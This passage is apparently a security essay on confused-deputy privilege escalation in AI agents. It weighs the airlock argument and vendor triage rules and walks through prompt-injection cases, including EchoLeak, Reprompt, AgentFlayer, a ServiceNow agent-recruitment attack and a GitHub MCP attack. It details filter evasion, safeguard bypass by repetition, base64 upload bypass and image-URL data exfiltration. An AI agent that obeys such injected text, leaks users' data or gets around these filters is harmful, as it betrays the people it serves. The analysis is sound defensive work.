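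For the same reason, the outsider doesn't count as already able to get the file just because they could have emailed Ana and asked for it. Some people would send it, but if such tricks counted as part of what an attacker can already do, *R*₀ would contain nearly everything and almost no attack would be an escalation.

The CVE Program's reference to security policy fits this baseline, and its rules also help in counting vulnerabilities. To decide whether two problems are separate vulnerabilities, the organizations that assign CVE numbers should consider whether each could be fixed independently. If a buffer overflow occurs only after an integer overflow, the two count as one vulnerability. Ana has found two vulnerabilities, because the company could fix the assistant without changing the website.

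But suppose the company forbids the administrator to send mail in Ana's name, and he does it through her assistant. No change to the assistant would stop him, because he controls the computer it runs on and can replace its software. The weakness is therefore in the company's decision to give him that control, and the assistant's developer can fairly reject the report. This reasoning doesn't apply to the salaries, because the server could refuse to supply them even to him.

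Actual reach still helps in deciding what to repair, but only if the analyst considers repairs in combination. Ana can still read salaries if only the assistant or only the website is fixed, so a ranking by how much each repair reduces her reach on its own would put both last.

Jha and colleagues look instead for the smallest set of security measures that makes the attacker's goal unreachable. They prove that this is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of items that includes at least one item from each of several sets. Here each set holds the steps of one attack, and the defender has to block at least one step in every attack. The company needs two repairs if Ana's two routes have no step in common, but if the website and the assistant use the same service account, limiting that account to payroll totals would block both routes. Finding the smallest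 set is computationally hard for large networks, so they also provide a faster method that may miss the best answer but has a proven limit on how far off it can be.

### Inserting an adversary into a program

Computer scientists have tried to define the confused deputy with mathematical precision, and their definitions make similar comparisons. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), offer what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks. They use a miniature programming language in which a program is a series of commands, each running with the authority of some principal:

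ρ₁{*c*₁} ∘ … ∘ *A*{•} ∘ … ∘ ρₙ{*c*ₙ}

The commands *c*₁ run with the authority ρ₁, and so on in order. Every memory location has an owner, and a command can write to a location only if its authority ranks at least as high as the owner's. The dot is a hole where the adversary can insert any commands, which run with the adversary's own authority, *A*.

The definition then considers each location that the adversary would like to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every set of commands the adversary might insert and every such location, at least one of these conditions holds when the program finishes:

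- **No adversary control.** The location would have ended with the same value whatever the adversary inserted.
- **Direct adversary write.** Some commands, running alone with only the adversary's authority, could have put that same value there.

A location that satisfies the "no adversary control" condition is like Larry Osterman's misplaced zero, which no attacker could influence. The "direct adversary write" condition formalizes the airlock argument. It compares a run that includes the deputy with a run of the adversary alone, as the test compares *R*₁ with *R*₀, and the comparison extends to the exact value written.

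In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a number from a location the adversary can write to into one the adversary can't. Whether the adversary puts 41 or 42 in the open location, the same number ends up in the protected one. Neither condition holds, so this is a confused-deputy attack, even though the adversary never named the protected location. In another example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value that the adversary controls. This is also an attack, because the adversary chooses between the numbers even though it supplies neither.

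Most useful assistants would fail this standard. When a client emails Ana to propose a meeting and the assistant adds it to her calendar, the client has influenced a calendar that he can't write to. The paper deals with the same difficulty in its version of the confused-deputy story, where a compiler (a program that translates source code) charges for each use. Customers can't write to the billing file, but they legitimately affect it, since what they submit determines the charge.

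Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark a principal as endorsed, meaning that it is knowingly acting on someone else's behalf. Commands that run under an endorsed principal are exempt from the definition, and only the unbroken stretches of program between them have to satisfy it. In the compiler, the programmer endorses the step that writes the bill but not the step before it, which saves the compiled program under a file name the customer chooses. That earlier step still fails the definition, because the customer can give the name of the billing file and have the compiler overwrite it.

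Endorsement serves the same purpose as *P*(*s*) but is less precise, because it exempts everything a step writes, whereas *P*(*s*) lists particular effects. If a mistake in the billing step let customers set their own charge to zero, the definition would not catch it. It would also miss an attack that enters through an endorsed step and does its damage later, because the later stretch, examined by itself, contains no hole for the adversary. This is a problem for agents because, to let the assistant handle meeting requests, a developer would have to endorse the step where the model reads the mail and decides what to do, which is the step where a prompt injection takes effect.

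The definition has two other limits. It covers writing but not reading, so it applies to a stranger deleting Ana's files but not to Ana learning her manager's salary. It also takes the initial contents of memory as given. The paper shows that a program with no hole passes automatically, even if it copies a location that the adversary can write to into a protected one. An analyst who treats the outsider's email as already in Ana's inbox when the analysis begins could miss the attack for the same reason.

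### A graph of permissions

Siu and colleagues wrote their definition for agents. They draw a graph whose nodes are users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself, with an edge from one node to another wherever the system permits access or influence. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent accesses a resource during the task, and the graph has an edge to that resource from the agent but not from the user. In their example, which is almost the same as Ana's, a user asks to see all employee salaries, and the agent fetches them from a database that only the agent may query.

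This definition uses the right baseline because it compares what the agent did with what the user has permission to do, so the leaky staff website would make no difference. Its weakness is that an edge gives access to either the whole database or none of it. If Ana has an edge to the salary database, retrieving her manager's salary doesn't count as an attack. Removing that edge would make so many budget reports count as attacks that the company would have to split the database into smaller nodes, with one for totals.

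The condition also applies only to authenticated users, which excludes the outsider. Siu and colleagues cover outsiders under indirect prompt injection, which they define to exclude any action that serves the user's task. One of their own examples fits neither definition. Their cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads a line on a recipe website telling it to pay with the card ending in 9876. Paying serves the task, so this is not an injection by their definition, and the website is not an authenticated user, so this is not a confused deputy case either. They call it a violation in their discussion because only the user should choose the card. But the formula that combines their security properties allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Only the formula's separate rule about information flow can then rule out the payment, and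 only if the graph has no edge from the website to the payment tool. In the test with three sets, charging that card is outside both *R*₀ and *P* for whoever wrote the website, so it is an escalation whether or not it serves the task.

Ana's salary request raises a similar problem. It passes the formula's source check, which requires only that the person giving the instruction be authenticated. The information-flow rule stops her if the text of the query counts as coming from her, since she has no edge to the database, but not if it counts as coming from the assistant, which has one.

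*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a simpler definition that does not require authentication. Under it, a confused deputy occurs when a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This definition covers the outsider if he counts as a user and his email counts as a request. But it also covers Ana when she asks for her payroll totals, unless someone has first recorded that she is entitled to them.

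## Which attacks through agents are redundant?

The test is easiest to apply when the attacker already controls the computer or owns everything in the conversation. Makers of agents get many reports of such attacks, and some publish rules for closing those reports. OpenClaw has unusually detailed rules. It is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can run commands, read and write files, and send messages. Its *Security trust model* and *Security Policy* both list kinds of report that the maintainers usually close without changing any code.

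Some of those reports describe redundant attacks. In others, the attacker gains a lot, but the maintainers close the report for a different reason.

### Attackers who gain nothing

OpenClaw's terminal interface has a shortcut, the exclamation mark, for running a command on the local machine. The operator (the person who runs the assistant) is sitting at that machine and could type the same command into any other terminal window. The command is in *R*₀(operator), so the shortcut is a redundant attack path, much like Chen's overlong file name, although people have reported it as remote injection. This assumes the assistant runs under the operator's own account. If a company ran it as administrator and let an ordinary employee type into it, the shortcut could give that employee control of the machine.

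A second group of reports describes attacks that require editing the assistant's configuration. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the files in its settings folder as a trusted operator. Those files control which tools the assistant has and whether it must ask before using them, so editing them can make it misbehave in almost any way. Usually the edits would come from the owner or from malware running under the owner's account, and either could do the same damage without the assistant.

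But write access to one folder is less than control of an account. Suppose Ana syncs her settings folder to a cloud drive, and an attacker has the password to the drive but no access to her laptop. He may be able to edit the settings so that the assistant runs a command on the laptop for him. That is an escalation even if he is called a trusted operator, because he couldn't run commands there before. OpenClaw has an audit command that looks for synced folders, among other mistakes.

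The same reasoning applies to the memory files where the assistant keeps notes between tasks. According to OpenClaw, anyone who can edit these files has already crossed the trusted operator boundary, so a report that begins with an attacker writing to them is out of scope. That is correct for malware on the laptop. But someone who never had write access to anything might also use an email to persuade the assistant to write an instruction into its own memory.

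The third kind of redundant attack happens in a private session. A user tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions, and the chatbot then misreports or deletes the user's own documents. The user could have done either without the chatbot. Ana, for example, could have deleted her folder herself instead of talking her assistant into it. For the attack to be redundant, the session must hold only that user's data, and its tools must use only that user's authority. Ana's conversation with her assistant is also private, but it doesn't meet these conditions because the assistant can query the salary database.

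### One boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's central program is the gateway, which checks who is calling, routes messages to the right conversation and enforces the rules about tools. It can also run commands on other devices that the operator pairs with it. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway. That boundary contains a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and OpenClaw does not promise to protect those people from each other. People who distrust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate accounts.

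To help people judge reports, OpenClaw publishes a table of features and the ways reporters commonly misread them. The table below paraphrases most of it and adds a column with the result of the test.

| Feature | Its purpose | Common misreading | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Identifies callers | Every message also needs a signature | A missing signature alone gives nobody a new effect |
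| Session key | Selects a conversation | It keeps one user out of another's conversations | Intended service under OpenClaw's rules, though the owner's rules may differ |
| Prompt guardrails | Make misuse of the model less likely | A successful prompt injection proves that someone bypassed the login | Depends on who wrote the injected text |
| Running scripts in the browser | Gives the operator a tool | Any way to run a script is a vulnerability | Intended service for the operator |
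| Local shell shortcut | Runs the operator's commands | It is remote injection | Redundant for an operator at the machine |
| Commands on paired devices | Let the operator control those devices | OpenClaw should treat this as access by an untrusted user | Intended service for the operator |
| Access across sessions | Lets agents on one gateway read and message each other's sessions | It breaks the isolation between tenants | Intended service under OpenClaw's rules, though the owner's rules may differ |

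Several of these are intended services, which is a different reason for closing a report. For example, an authorized sender can use a chat command to export a conversation to any location on the host, the machine where the gateway runs. A sender who is messaging from a phone and has no account on the host couldn't write that file without the assistant. OpenClaw still closes the report because its rules allow authorized senders to do this. A company that connects its whole staff to one assistant may not realize that it has given them all this ability.

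OpenClaw uses an airlock argument to defend how its gateway approves new devices. By default, the gateway can approve a device automatically after logging in to it over SSH, a protocol for remote logins, and reading its key. People have reported this as a vulnerability. OpenClaw answers that the key must match exactly and must already be stored under the operator's account, on a machine the operator controls. An attacker who can arrange that can already run commands on the device, which is what the approval lets the gateway do.

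Other reports on the list show no effect at all, so they don't describe attacks, redundant or not. Some are about a page that lacks HSTS, a setting that makes browsers require an encrypted connection, but the page is reachable only from the same computer. Others are about alleged flaws in the signature checks on a path for incoming Discord messages, but OpenClaw's code has no such path.

Access across sessions is the hardest item to classify. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben message the same OpenClaw assistant through their company's Slack. With the default settings, an agent running outside a sandbox can read every session on the gateway, so Ben can ask it for Ana's conversations, which he could not read without it. OpenClaw closes reports of this kind of access because it does not offer to keep one user out of another's sessions, but if the company's rules give Ben no right to Ana's conversations,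 he has escalated his privileges. In its guide, OpenClaw calls a shared Slack workspace a "real risk" and warns that any allowed sender may be able to extract files and credentials that the assistant can reach.

### Another user's data

Microsoft's rules for rating attacks on AI systems focus on whether an attack affects someone other than the attacker. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any interaction from them. If the user has to click something, the rating drops one grade to important. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. For attacks that reconstruct what other users typed, the rating ranges from important for confidential material to low for general or public material.

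Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the versions of its Copilot assistant that people use with personal accounts, but it typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

For a chatbot whose sessions contain only their own user's data, asking about a second user gives nearly the same answers as the test. The rule works less well when an agent has authority that belongs to no user. When Ana gets her manager's salary from the assistant, the assistant queries the database through a service account, and Ana is acting on her own behalf. Her manager may never have used the assistant, so it is unclear whether the salary is "another user's data". Microsoft could still accept such a report, because it reserves the right to classify problems that its list doesn't cover. But an engineer who copied the rule for an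 agent like Ana's might close the report.

Microsoft also excludes extraction of the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. This exclusion is harder to justify with an airlock argument, because an ordinary user has no other way to read the prompt and its text is therefore not in *R*₀(user). The user learns something new whether the exclusion is interpreted as permission for every user to see the prompt, which would make reading it an intended service, or as a decision not to defend a secret.

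There is still a good case for the exclusion. According to a summary by TecnetOne, a technology company, OWASP's generative AI project holds that exposure of a system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself, but becomes dangerous if the prompt contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce security. Attackers can also work out many of the rules in a prompt by talking to the model and watching what it refuses. A developer who puts a database password in the prompt has therefore made a mistake before anyone extracts it, and whoever reads the password may gain access to the whole database. An engineer should judge a report of that leak by what the password gives access to.

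### John Russell's four findings

These rules led to a public dispute in January 2026, when John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published a post about four problems he had found in Copilot. According to TecnetOne, he had exposed the system prompt through direct and indirect prompt injection, bypassed file upload restrictions, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) reports that Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

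Microsoft argued that the behavior crossed none of its defined security boundaries, affected only the user's own session, and gave Russell no unauthorized data or extra privileges. Some experts added that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so this behavior should be expected from any of them. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, and concluded that Microsoft's input validation was at fault.

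The comparison with Claude is evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but it doesn't show whether Russell gained anything, because many avoidable bugs give an attacker nothing. The experts' point doesn't settle this either, since unavoidable behavior can still expose someone's files to a stranger. Deciding whether there was an escalation requires checking who gained what from each finding.

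The upload bypass drew the most attention. Russell encoded a forbidden file in base64, which represents any file as ordinary text, and uploaded the text. He could then reconstruct the file inside the session. He already had the file and could have examined it on his own computer, so its contents gave him no new information. The bypass did let him put a forbidden type of file on Microsoft's side of the filter. That could matter if the filter protects Microsoft's systems from dangerous files, but the published accounts describe no harm beyond his session.

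Anyone with a Linux computer can run Linux commands, but not on Microsoft's machines. If Copilot provides an environment to run code for users, running code there is an intended service, or close to one. This conclusion depends on the environment being isolated. A command that could reach another customer's session or a Microsoft credential would clearly be an escalation. The bounty program also excludes cases where the model only simulates running code, so a researcher must first show that the command ran.

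Direct injection gave Russell the system prompt, which Microsoft doesn't promise to protect. Indirect injection exposed the same text, but it is more worrying because the instruction can come from someone other than the user. If a stranger's document makes Copilot show Ana its system prompt, the stranger learns nothing, but he has controlled what Copilot did in her session. Engineers can reasonably dismiss the leaked prompt and still investigate what else the document could have made Copilot do.

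TecnetOne mentions a case like this, where a hidden prompt in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. A stranger who sends Ana such a document can interrupt her work in a way he couldn't before. The escalation is small, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty program excludes denial-of-service attacks.

Microsoft did patch another Copilot attack on January 13, about a week after Russell's disclosure. Varonis Threat Labs, which named the attack Reprompt, had found that a link to Copilot could carry a prompt that ran when the victim clicked it. The attacker's server then sent more questions, and Copilot answered them with the victim's location, recent files and travel plans. Copilot's safeguards blocked the first request for this data, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. HackingPassion reports that the attack kept running after the victim closed the tab.

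The attacker in Reprompt had no access to the victim's account, but received Copilot's answers about the victim's files on his own server. Reprompt therefore fits Microsoft's description of a prompt injection that steals another user's data after a click. The session would have been redundant if the victim had typed the same questions, because Copilot would have shown them their own files.

### Two reasons to close a report

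Microsoft replied to Russell that he had gained nothing outside his own session and had crossed no boundary Microsoft defends. The first is a factual claim about the attacker, which a researcher can refute with a demonstration. The second depends on what Microsoft has undertaken to prevent, which Microsoft can decide for itself.

A reader can often tell whether an attack is redundant or merely excluded by the maker's policy by imagining that the policy changes. If Microsoft promised to keep system prompts secret, extracting one would become a vulnerability, although the attacker would learn the same thing he learns now. If OpenClaw promised to protect laptops from their own operators, an operator using the shell shortcut would still gain nothing, because she could run the same command in another window.

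Some exclusions have nothing to do with redundancy. Microsoft typically pays no bounty for types of vulnerability that it is already working to mitigate broadly, or for those someone else has reported. It may be willing to fix these flaws but not to pay for more examples. Microsoft also says that a report outside the Copilot program may still earn an award under its standard policy. OpenClaw excludes reports that depend on exposing the assistant to the public internet, which its documentation tells people not to do. Even so, a stranger who finds an exposed assistant may gain control of a computer.

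When an attack is correctly judged redundant, the owner of the machine doesn't need to change the agent, but does need to deal with any malware that already controls the account. When the agent's maker has only declined responsibility, the danger remains, and the owner has to change the settings, give the agent less access or accept the risk.

### An email that runs a command

OpenClaw's exclusion of attacks that rely only on prompt injection is the most important example, because the attacker can be a complete outsider. Suppose Ana installs OpenClaw on her laptop, keeps the default settings and connects her email. With these settings, OpenClaw runs commands directly on the laptop without asking for approval, and the sandbox, an isolated environment that could contain them, is off. The outsider sends his invoice with the hidden paragraph, which this time contains an instruction to run a shell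 command. When Ana asks for a summary of her mail, the model follows the instruction and the gateway runs the command.

The outsider can now run commands on Ana's laptop with whatever access the assistant has. He had no other way to do this, and neither Ana nor her company gave him that access, so this is a severe escalation.

OpenClaw's maintainers would probably close the report, because their policy requires an attack to bypass the login, the tool policy, the sandbox or another documented boundary. Here Ana had logged in properly and made the request herself. The tool policy allowed shell commands, and the sandbox and approval prompts were both off.

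One reason for the rule is that OpenClaw holds that the model "is **not** a trusted principal" and that everyone should assume injected text can manipulate it. The project therefore tells operators to decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and to rely on the model last. On this view, the maintainers learn nothing new from another demonstration that someone fooled the model, and it gives them no particular code to repair. A command that escapes the sandbox reveals a specific flaw they can fix. The maintainers also have little capacity for reports they can't act on, because they have no budget for bounties and receive many findings generated by AI scanners.

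These are sensible reasons for limiting what the project promises, but they don't make the attack redundant. *R*₁(*s*) includes the outsider's command because of the assumption that anyone's text can manipulate the model. If the model reliably ignored text from strangers, the outsider would gain nothing by sending the email.

The rule is also less convincing with the default settings. OpenClaw relies on controls outside the model to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, but two of the main controls are off when Ana starts. OpenClaw describes running commands without approval as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. Ana may be that operator, but she still gets mail from strangers. A list of people allowed to message the assistant doesn't keep out the invoice, because Ana herself asks the assistant to read it.

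OpenClaw warns about this danger, advising operators to treat content from automatic feeds, such as a Gmail connection, as untrusted and to combine such feeds with strict limits on tools. A researcher might still argue for a CVE number, since the CVE Program's rules cover default settings that allow direct exploitation. The maintainers could answer that Ana chose to connect her mailbox to an assistant with a shell.

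Suppose Ana now turns the sandbox on, and another email causes a command to run outside it. The maintainers would treat this as a possible vulnerability because the attack bypassed a boundary they defend, although the outsider has gained the same control of her laptop as before.

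## Why does the airlock argument fail when the agent is a confused deputy?

OpenClaw's maintainers could defend closing the report on the first email by saying that the agent only did what it was allowed to do. An engineer can say the same about nearly every successful prompt injection, because a hijacked agent uses credentials and tools it really has. The airlock argument depends on what the attacker could already do, while this defense is based only on what the agent was allowed to do. Confusing the two is a mistake much older than language models, and people who use this defense sometimes cite Raymond Chen because it sounds like the airlock argument.

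### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler in a Tymshare directory called SYSX. The compiler ran with the authority of the customer who started it, and the customer could name a file for its debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which lets a program write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.

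A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had home files license. The debugging output overwrote the records, and Tymshare lost its billing information. Hardy does not say whether the customer did this on purpose.

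This is an escalation under the three-set test, because the customer had no other way to write to BILL and the rules did not allow customers to do so. The new capability was crude, since debugging output is better suited to ruining a bill than to forging one.

Hardy considers which check should have prevented this and finds problems with each candidate. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse to write only to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. The operating system had applied its rule correctly. Hardy concludes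 that the code was right when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received home files license. To foresee the problem, the engineers would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its home files license, and no way to specify which one a request should use. It was supposed to write statistics with the license and debugging output with the customer's authority, but both requests looked the same to the operating system. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which a program uses automatically because of who it runs as, without naming the grant it relies on.

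Tymshare added a system call that let a program pick one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler used only the customer's authority for debugging output, a request to open BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. Hardy came to believe that operating systems should be built on a different foundation, capabilities.

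Ana's assistant has the same structure, with her account in place of the customer's authority and the service account in place of the license. The agent is harder to repair in one respect. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each once the system call existed. In an agent, the model chooses every tool call, and there may be no line of code that separates actions taken for Ana from those taken for a stranger who emailed her.

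### Whose permissions count

The Tymshare attack worked because the compiler had permission to write to BILL, so an engineer would have been wrong to close the case by pointing out that permission.

The airlock argument works only if the privileges an attack requires already allow its result. The compiler's license covers every file in SYSX, but the customer needed only to run the compiler and name a file. The rules don't let someone with just those privileges overwrite the billing records. The argument seems to work only if the engineer switches between the customer's privileges and the compiler's partway through.

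Programmers argued over this point in May 2025 in an online discussion, *GitHub MCP exploited*, about an attack in which a stranger used someone's agent to read private code. One commenter said that most of the vulnerability reports at their job were long ways of saying that if you authorize X to do Y and attackers take X, they can do Y. Another added Chen's line about the airtight hatchway. A third said that reports to a bug bounty program often depended on the attacker first getting complete control of the system, without explaining how.

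The airlock argument is right about those reports because taking X is the hard part. In the GitHub attack, taking X required only a post on a public page. Another commenter replied that the attacker is not the person who gave the agent access, and that the attacker can post publicly but cannot open the private code.

Someone in the same discussion recognized this as a confused deputy problem and proposed that an agent should never be able to do more than its user. That rule would stop Ana from getting her manager's salary, but it would not prevent the GitHub attack, in which the agent had exactly the same access as its user and the attacker was a third person with much less.

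Other commenters blamed the user for giving an agent access to everything. They may be right that the user is the one who should change something. One of the researchers who found the attack agreed that such broad access was a problem, but said people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one project at a time. The user's carelessness explains how the stranger got the private code, but the stranger couldn't read that code before the attack.

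Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem and suggest analyzing it with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from. An inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs authority to open it and then reads whatever strangers have sent. The first graph shows what authority is available for a tool call. The second is needed to determine whether the content that led to the call has any right to use that authority, since the agent's permission to act doesn't settle this.

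### Four demonstrations

In 2025, security researchers published four attacks on agents that show how varied the attacker's starting position and the borrowed authority can be.

| Product | Attacker and starting position | Authority used | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An outsider who can email an employee | The employee's | Confidential text from the employee's Copilot session |
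| Customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio | An outsider who can email the agent | The builder's connections | Customer records |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | A user who can create tickets but not read other people's | An administrator's | The contents of a forbidden ticket |
| Agent connected to GitHub | Anyone who can post on a public project | The account owner's | Private data, published in the public project |

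In all four cases, the attacker could not have produced the result from their own account or email address, and the rules did not grant it to someone in the attacker's position. The cases differ in how the attacker's text reached the agent and how the result came back.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then giving the model whatever looks relevant. Only employees can log in to it, but an outsider can add to the material it searches by sending an email. Aim Labs discovered an attack that needed no other access. Ravia (2025) describes it on their behalf in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

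To get the email past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, the researchers worded it as instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. To get Copilot's searches to retrieve it for questions on many topics, they made it long and divided it into sections on everyday subjects such as onboarding and leave, each containing the same instructions.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically, so nobody had to click anything. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on that list that would fetch other web pages on request,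 and they used it to send the data to their server. The email also included an instruction never to mention it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

Everything in the model's context was exposed, including the chat history and any company documents that Copilot had fetched. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that would bring up the email, and Ravia gives no success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, describes the result as "remote, unauthenticated data exfiltration".

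Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a *suid* binary, a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. In both cases the attacker uses someone else's authority, but the Unix attacker starts the privileged program himself. With EchoLeak, the employee starts Copilot for her own reasons, and the outsider only needs to have left text where Copilot will read it.

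Ravia also argues that an email from outside a company should not be able to "relate to" the company's privileged data. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what people use Copilot for. If a client emails Ana to ask when her company will deliver an order, Copilot has to look in her files to draft an answer. The client gains nothing he shouldn't have as long as Ana decides what to send. In EchoLeak, the outsider's text determined which data the model selected and where that data went.

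Several parts of the attack were ordinary bugs, such as the link filter that missed a format. Microsoft could fix those without changing how the model handles text from strangers. The fixes would block this route for getting data out, but an attacker who could still direct the model by email could use another route just as well.

### A customer-service agent

The consulting firm McKinsey made a customer-service agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for companies building their own agents, and Microsoft promoted the agent as an example. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of that agent. The agent read each email that arrived in a customer-service inbox, looked up details about the customer, and forwarded the request to the right representative.

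The researchers had already used an email to make the agent reveal the names of its data files and tools. In a second email, they asked for a file listing which employee looked after which customer, and the agent emailed back the whole file. They then told it to use its connection to Salesforce, a customer database, and received dozens of customer records, with no employee taking part at any stage.

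Here the agent had no user whose permissions it could use. Its builder had set up the Salesforce connection in advance, and the agent had the same access whoever wrote to it. The result of comparing the agent's privileges with those of "the user" would therefore depend on who counted as the user. If the builder did, every request would pass. The check should compare the agent's privileges with those of the sender, who is entitled to have a question answered and perhaps to see their own record.

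Looking up a customer to help a representative has a different effect from sending that customer's record to someone else. The reply is therefore not an intended service, even though the company published the address so that strangers could write to it.

Zenity Labs describes the stolen data as the company's entire customer database, but the demonstration produced less. The replica's file had about ten rows, and the Salesforce reply contained as many records as would fit in one email. An attacker could send more emails, but the researchers don't report copying a large database that way. They also don't show that anyone took data from McKinsey's own agent.

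Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it in April 2025 and paid Zenity $8,000. The fix seems to have been mainly a filter for prompt injections, and Zenity warned that other wordings would get past it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* agreed that the fix covered only the attack as described. Its author is generally suspicious of vendors' security reports but took Zenity's seriously because Microsoft had.

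### A ticket in ServiceNow

The attacker in the next case has an account with few privileges. Companies use ServiceNow for tasks such as managing IT support requests, and its Now Assist agents can help. An agent that can't finish a task alone can find another agent on its team to help. In a report for the security company AppOmni, Aaron Costello describes how he used this feature in an attack.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to first copy in the description of a specific other ticket, which the system's access rules prevented the user from opening. The new ticket also said the agent could look for another agent to help.

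An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarize tickets, but it recruited a second agent that could also change them. The second agent opened the forbidden ticket and copied its description into the new one. The low-privileged user owned the new ticket, so could now read the copied description. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

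This worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The attack is therefore worse when an administrator starts the conversation. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role, which is an escalation even by MITRE's narrow definition because the user gains permissions of their own.

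ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behavior was intended, and updated the documentation. Costello similarly told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that the attack "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from the default settings. ServiceNow did intend agents to recruit one another and to act with the administrator's privileges, but its access rules also denied this user access to the ticket. An engineer who hears that a behavior is intended should therefore ask whether the maker intended it for the person who ends up with the result. Costello's report also promotes an AppOmni product for monitoring agents, which is a reason for caution about how common such attacks are, though ServiceNow's confirmation settles that this one was possible.

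### A public issue on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an issue could make an agent publish the contents of the owner's private repositories. This attack started the online discussion about Chen.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol. They posted an issue on the public repository with instructions hidden in a request for information about the game's author. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, opened the private repositories, and put what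 it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, his plan to move to South America, and his salary.

The owner was entitled to read issues, open his private repositories and propose changes to his public one. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, and that the agent could reach the private data because the server worked through the user's account. If GitHub had checked each of the agent's requests separately against the owner's permissions, it would have found nothing wrong.

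"It was allowed to" sounds most convincing in this case. The stranger's gain is clear only when we compare what the stranger could do before and after the attack. The stranger could already read the public repository and post on it. After the attack, the stranger could also read private facts that the owner had never decided to publish.

As in Hardy's story, it is hard to find a faulty component. Invariant Labs says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone by changing that code. The tools were all trustworthy. The owner's token gave the agent access to the account, and it was harmless until the agent began reading text from strangers. Similarly, the compiler's handling of file names was harmless until someone gave the compiler a license to write in SYSX.

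In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. That would catch a password being added to a pull request, but it is unlikely to catch a sentence about someone's salary or travel plans, because the sentence doesn't look like a credential.

### Attacks that usually fail

Even if an injection rarely works, an outsider gains something when it does. A low success rate makes the escalation less severe, but the attacker can often try again.

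If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.01, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95. An attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance, so cutting the success rate to one in a thousand raises the number of attempts to about 3,000. That may be a lot of email to send to one victim, but an attacker who is willing to rob any company can spread the attempts across many.

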